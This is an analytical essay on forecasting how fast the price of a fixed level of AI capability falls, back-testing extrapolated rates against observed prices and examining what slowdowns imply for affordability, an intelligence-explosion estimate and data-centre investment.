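In an essay for Epoch AI, Denain imagines that the first AI able to perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the fastest cost reductions continue, he writes, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He doesn't extend the projection past two years, and he warns that the decline might slow.

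Three more years at 10x would bring the cost to $0.50. If the rate instead drops to 1.49x after the second year, the cost after five years is

$500 / 1.49³ = $151,

which is 300 times as much. The result depends mainly on when the slowdown starts.

| Years at 10x | Years at 1.49x | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $1,014 |
| 2 | 3 | $151 |
| 3 | 2 | $23 |
| 4 | 1 | $3.36 |
| 5 | 0 | $0.50 |

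Each extra year of fast decline lowers the final cost by a factor of 6.7. The rate after the slowdown matters much less. If the slowdown comes after two years, the final cost is $228 at a later rate of 1.3x and $86 at 1.8x.

The early rate is also uncertain. If the price fell 5x a year, the low end of Denain's range, the task would cost $16 after five years without a slowdown and about $600 if the decline slowed after the second year. The slowdown would then raise the forecast price 38-fold instead of 300-fold, because the early and later rates differ less.

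Many forecasts predict when a task will become cheap enough to be worth doing. A slowdown after the second year delays these dates far more when the price limit is low. The AI's price falls below $1,000 in 1.7 years with or without the slowdown, but the wait for it to fall below $100 grows from 2.7 years to 6, and the wait for $1 grows from 4.7 years to nearly 18.

### Back-testing on the oldest levels

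The GPT-3.5 level cost $0.07 in October 2024, according to Epoch AI, and $0.025 on 24 November 2026. The table shows the forecasts that three rates would have given for the later date.

| Rate extended | Origin of the rate | Forecast | Error against $0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21x a year | GPT-3.5 level, November 2022 to October 2024 | $0.0001 | 240 times too low |
| 3.5x a year | GPT-3 level, December 2023 to October 2024 | $0.005 | 5 times too low |
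| 1.49x a year | Hardware price-performance | $0.030 | 20% too high |

The forecast based on the hardware rate was the most accurate by a wide margin, but it relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI calculated that rate from chip sales up to the end of 2025. A forecaster in 2024 would more likely have used Epoch AI's earlier figure of 1.3x, which gives $0.040, or 60% too high. That is still much closer than the other two forecasts.

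The 3.5x forecast looks better for mid-March 2026, when it gives $0.011 and LFM2-8B-A1B was on sale for $0.0125. If that model meets the GPT-3.5 level, 3.5x a year was nearly right for 17 months, and the price forecast from the hardware rate was three times too high. The price then rose when the offer ended, which none of these constant rates can reproduce.

The 21x forecast should have looked doubtful from the start, because its final price of $0.0001 per million tokens is far below the cost of serving a model. NVIDIA's *What is the current cloud accelerator pricing landscape for LLM inference* (2026) advertises a cost of $0.02 per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B on the company's B200 chips. A GPT-3.5-level model can be smaller, but it would have to cost 200 times less to run to match the forecast price.

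Over shorter periods, forecasts that extend the latest rate are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The next table uses Epoch AI's MMLU prices and extends the rate of decline from one year of a level's age to the following year.

| Level | Year extended | Fall in that year | Forecast a year later | Actual price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | First | 3x | $6.67 | $0.56 | 12 times too high |
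| GPT-3 | Second | 36x | $0.016 | $0.07 | 4.5 times too low |
| GPT-3.5 | First | 27x | $0.028 | $0.07 | 2.5 times too low |
| GPT-4 | First | 2.5x | $6.00 | $0.18 | 33 times too high |

The two largest errors are forecasts that were too high. Both are for levels that had little competition in their first year, so their prices fell more slowly then than they did later. The two-phase model would also have failed here, since it has no slow start. The hardware rate would have done even worse. For the GPT-4 level, it gives about $10 in March 2025, when the actual price was $0.18.

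*Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026), from the investment manager GSFM, reports a price of $0.05 per million tokens for GPT-4's capability in January 2026, down 3.6-fold from $0.18 in February 2025. If the price had kept falling at the GPT-4 level's average of 17x a year, it would have reached about $0.013, while the hardware rate would have brought it to $0.12.

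This comparison is loose because GSFM doesn't describe its test of equal intelligence in the passage that gives the price, and it starts from $60, which was GPT-4's price for output alone. If $0.05 is also an output price, the blended price was probably even lower and the fall steeper. Either way, the price decline at the GPT-4 level does not seem to have slowed to the hardware rate in the level's third year.

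### Altman's tenfold fall every 12 months

In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months. As an example, he cited a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman's example of a 150-fold drop is hard to match to the prices. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, a fifth of GPT-4's price. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, which came out that July at $0.26, or 1/144 of GPT-4's price, but that model scores lower than GPT-4 on MMLU. The price fell about 4x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and about 40x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, so Altman's 10x is a reasonable middle figure for that period.

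Altman's rate of 10x a year has not held since for the oldest levels. At that rate from the date of his post, the GPT-3.5 level would have cost about $0.001 in November 2026, 22 times less than it did. Altman called Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, far weaker than his rate. A doubling every 18 months is 1.6x a year, the same rate at which the GPT-3.5 level's price has fallen since October 2024.

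Altman concluded that lower prices lead to much more use. A slowdown weakens this conclusion for tasks that an old level can do but that are still too expensive. It hardly matters for tasks that are already almost free. Appenzeller calculated in 2024 that a GPT-3-class model could process everything a person says in a year, at ten hours of speech a day, for about $2. This would cost under $1 at the November 2026 price and two cents if the price had fallen 10x a year, but few people would build a different product because of that gap.

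Appenzeller also found that prices fell 10x a year but was more careful about extending that rate. He said it might slow because language models get cheaper for several independent reasons, whereas steady trends in chips had made the falling cost of personal computers easy to predict.

### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that people with small budgets will eventually have AI almost as good as the best. In part of the argument, they assume that the effective size of the model a user can afford at $0.01 per million tokens grows 9x every year. To be conservative, they took this rate from the slowest of Epoch AI's price trends.

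A model's training computation rises roughly with the square of its size, so a model nine times as large represents 81 times as much. Better training methods add another factor of 2.8 a year. The training computation behind the best models grows 5x a year in the paper, and better methods add the same 2.8x. A user whose affordable model grows by a factor *r* each year therefore gains on the best models only if

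r² × 2.8 > 5 × 2.8, or r > 2.2.

The assumed 9x a year is easily fast enough to keep the user from falling further behind in computation, and so is the 4.6x a year that the researchers later measured for open-weight models. At the hardware rate of 1.49x or the GPT-3.5 level's 1.6x, the user would fall further behind every year.

Whether the slow rate affects a user depends on their budget. If a level's price, like GPT-3.5's, reaches $0.07 at about two years old, it would fall to $0.01 in another 11 months at 9x a year, but in almost five years at the hardware rate. A user with $1 to spend would hardly notice the difference, since levels tend to fall below that price during their fast phase. The paper's data on the gap between cheap and leading models use a budget of $0.50 to $1, so they can't show whether the slowdown makes poorer users fall behind the leading models.

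A slowdown would delay the decline of the leader's advantage but not necessarily prevent it. Each further increase in computation improves a model's predictions less, so the advantage eventually shrinks even if the leader's lead in computation keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any measure of performance with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. The proof covers every pair of growth rates, as long as the slower one is positive.

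The delay could be long. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much training computation. Under the 9x assumption, the error of the model that a fixed budget buys would halve in ten months, at least until that model caught up with the best one. At the hardware rate, halving the error would take two and a half years.

For measures with no upper limit, the gap between a cheap model and the best one can last forever. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours, wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, and will eventually see little difference between the two models. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks and will always gain from using the best model. That gain would be larger if prices fell more slowly once they were low.

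The gap matters for regulation. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period when only large organisations have the most powerful models, so governments can regulate a few companies. If price declines slow before everyone can afford a capability, the window lasts longer.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Tadepalli uses the rate at which AI becomes more efficient to estimate whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. This would be a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, with no additional chips or human researchers. It requires efficiency to grow faster than the research effort that produces it. Tadepalli's central estimates, in logarithmic units, are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort. Their ratio, the efficiency return, is

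0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. It also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, which Tadepalli considers more likely.

The ratio is so close to 1 that a small slowdown would change the conclusion. The estimate of 3.2x a year from open-weight prices has half the weight in the 0.92. If that estimate were 2.9x, the ratio would be exactly 1. If hosts' costs fell as fast as Epoch AI's 2025 chip data suggest, the estimate would be about 2.4x and the ratio 0.9.

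The choice of level matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found rates of 31x for the highest GPQA Diamond band and 1.7x for the lowest. Dividing each by the hardware rate and using the results in place of the 3.2x gives ratios of about 2.2 and 0.5. These ratios are rough because the bands include closed models, so their rates reflect competition as well as efficiency. An AI company would probably spend most of its computation on difficult research tasks, so the higher bands are more relevant, at least at first.

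Tadepalli allows for uncertainty about the rate by running 200,000 simulations. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Each simulation still assumes that efficiency responds to better technology in the same way at every stage.

A fixed N_min would make that assumption false. Efficiency on a given task would approach a ceiling, and the efficiency return would fall towards zero. Cheaper hardware could not make up for this, because the model holds the supply of chips constant. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense requires the acceleration to continue indefinitely, so it would be impossible, although a temporary acceleration could still be large.

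Efficiency might keep growing despite the ceiling, for two reasons. First, AI researchers might find methods that keep lowering N_min. Second, Tadepalli also counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, so efficiency could keep growing after the cost of an adequate answer stops falling. The price of a fixed score does not measure this second kind of gain.

### New levels start the fall again

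The strongest counterargument is that few buyers want the same level of capability forever. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. The price of o1-class capability then fell 27-fold within two quarters. If the price of every new level falls quickly at first, a buyer who keeps moving to higher levels may always switch before the decline slows.

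Suppose a new level appears every year at $20 per million tokens, becomes 10x cheaper in each of its first two years and then gets cheaper at the hardware rate. A buyer who switches every year to the year-old level always pays $2. A buyer who stays with the first level pays $2, then $0.20, then $0.13, then $0.09. The buyer who switches avoids the slowdown and gets a better model each year, but never pays less. The 10x rate determines only how much this buyer saves by waiting a year instead of using the newest level.

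Even that assumes that every new level starts at the same price, but the cost of the best performance has been rising. Suppose each new level started at three times the cost of the last, which is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. A buyer who stayed one year behind would then pay three times as much each year as the year before, even though each level's price fell tenfold.

A buyer with a fixed budget sees slower improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found that the GPQA Diamond scores of best-value models rose about half as fast when they held the cost of a run constant. They estimate that a typical score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year if costs could increase, and to 66% if costs could not. The difference was smaller in mathematics and programming.

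Not all buyers keep moving to the newest level, either. Fortune (2026) reported that the investment firm Citadel Securities saw a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the "everyday" AI that the rest of the economy uses. The other firms may still upgrade, but they are more likely to use levels that are already cheap.

### Which rate a question needs

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, distinguishes the cost of reaching a fixed score from the score that a fixed sum can buy. A level's annual reduction factor measures only how fast the cost of a fixed score falls. METR adds that new models often reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any cost, so there is no price to extrapolate from until a model first reaches the level.

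The rate for a young level suits questions about the first year or two after a capability appears, such as when a newly possible task will cost less than paying a person to do it, or how soon many people will be able to afford a dangerous capability that only one company's flagship model has. The forecaster also has to judge how long the fast phase will last, and the back-tests suggest trying several end dates.

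A firm can use the rate at which prices fall for an old capability level to budget for a service that already works well enough, such as one that sorts customers' emails. If the firm can't switch models, even that rate may be too fast, because the price of an unchanged model can stay the same for years.

For such a budget, the total cost depends much less on the rate of decline than the final price does. A firm that processes a trillion tokens a month at $0.025 per million pays $25,000 a month. Over five years, it would pay about $650,000 if the price fell steadily at the hardware rate and about $130,000 if it fell 10x a year. The final prices would differ by a factor of more than 13,000, but the totals would differ only fivefold because most of the spending comes early.

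Investors in data centres need to forecast what customers will pay to use a chip, whichever level of model runs on it, because the data centres' income depends on that price. An old level can keep getting cheaper without reducing this income if customers move to newer models that cost more. Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley considered up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. The borrowers are companies that built data centres before signing tenants.
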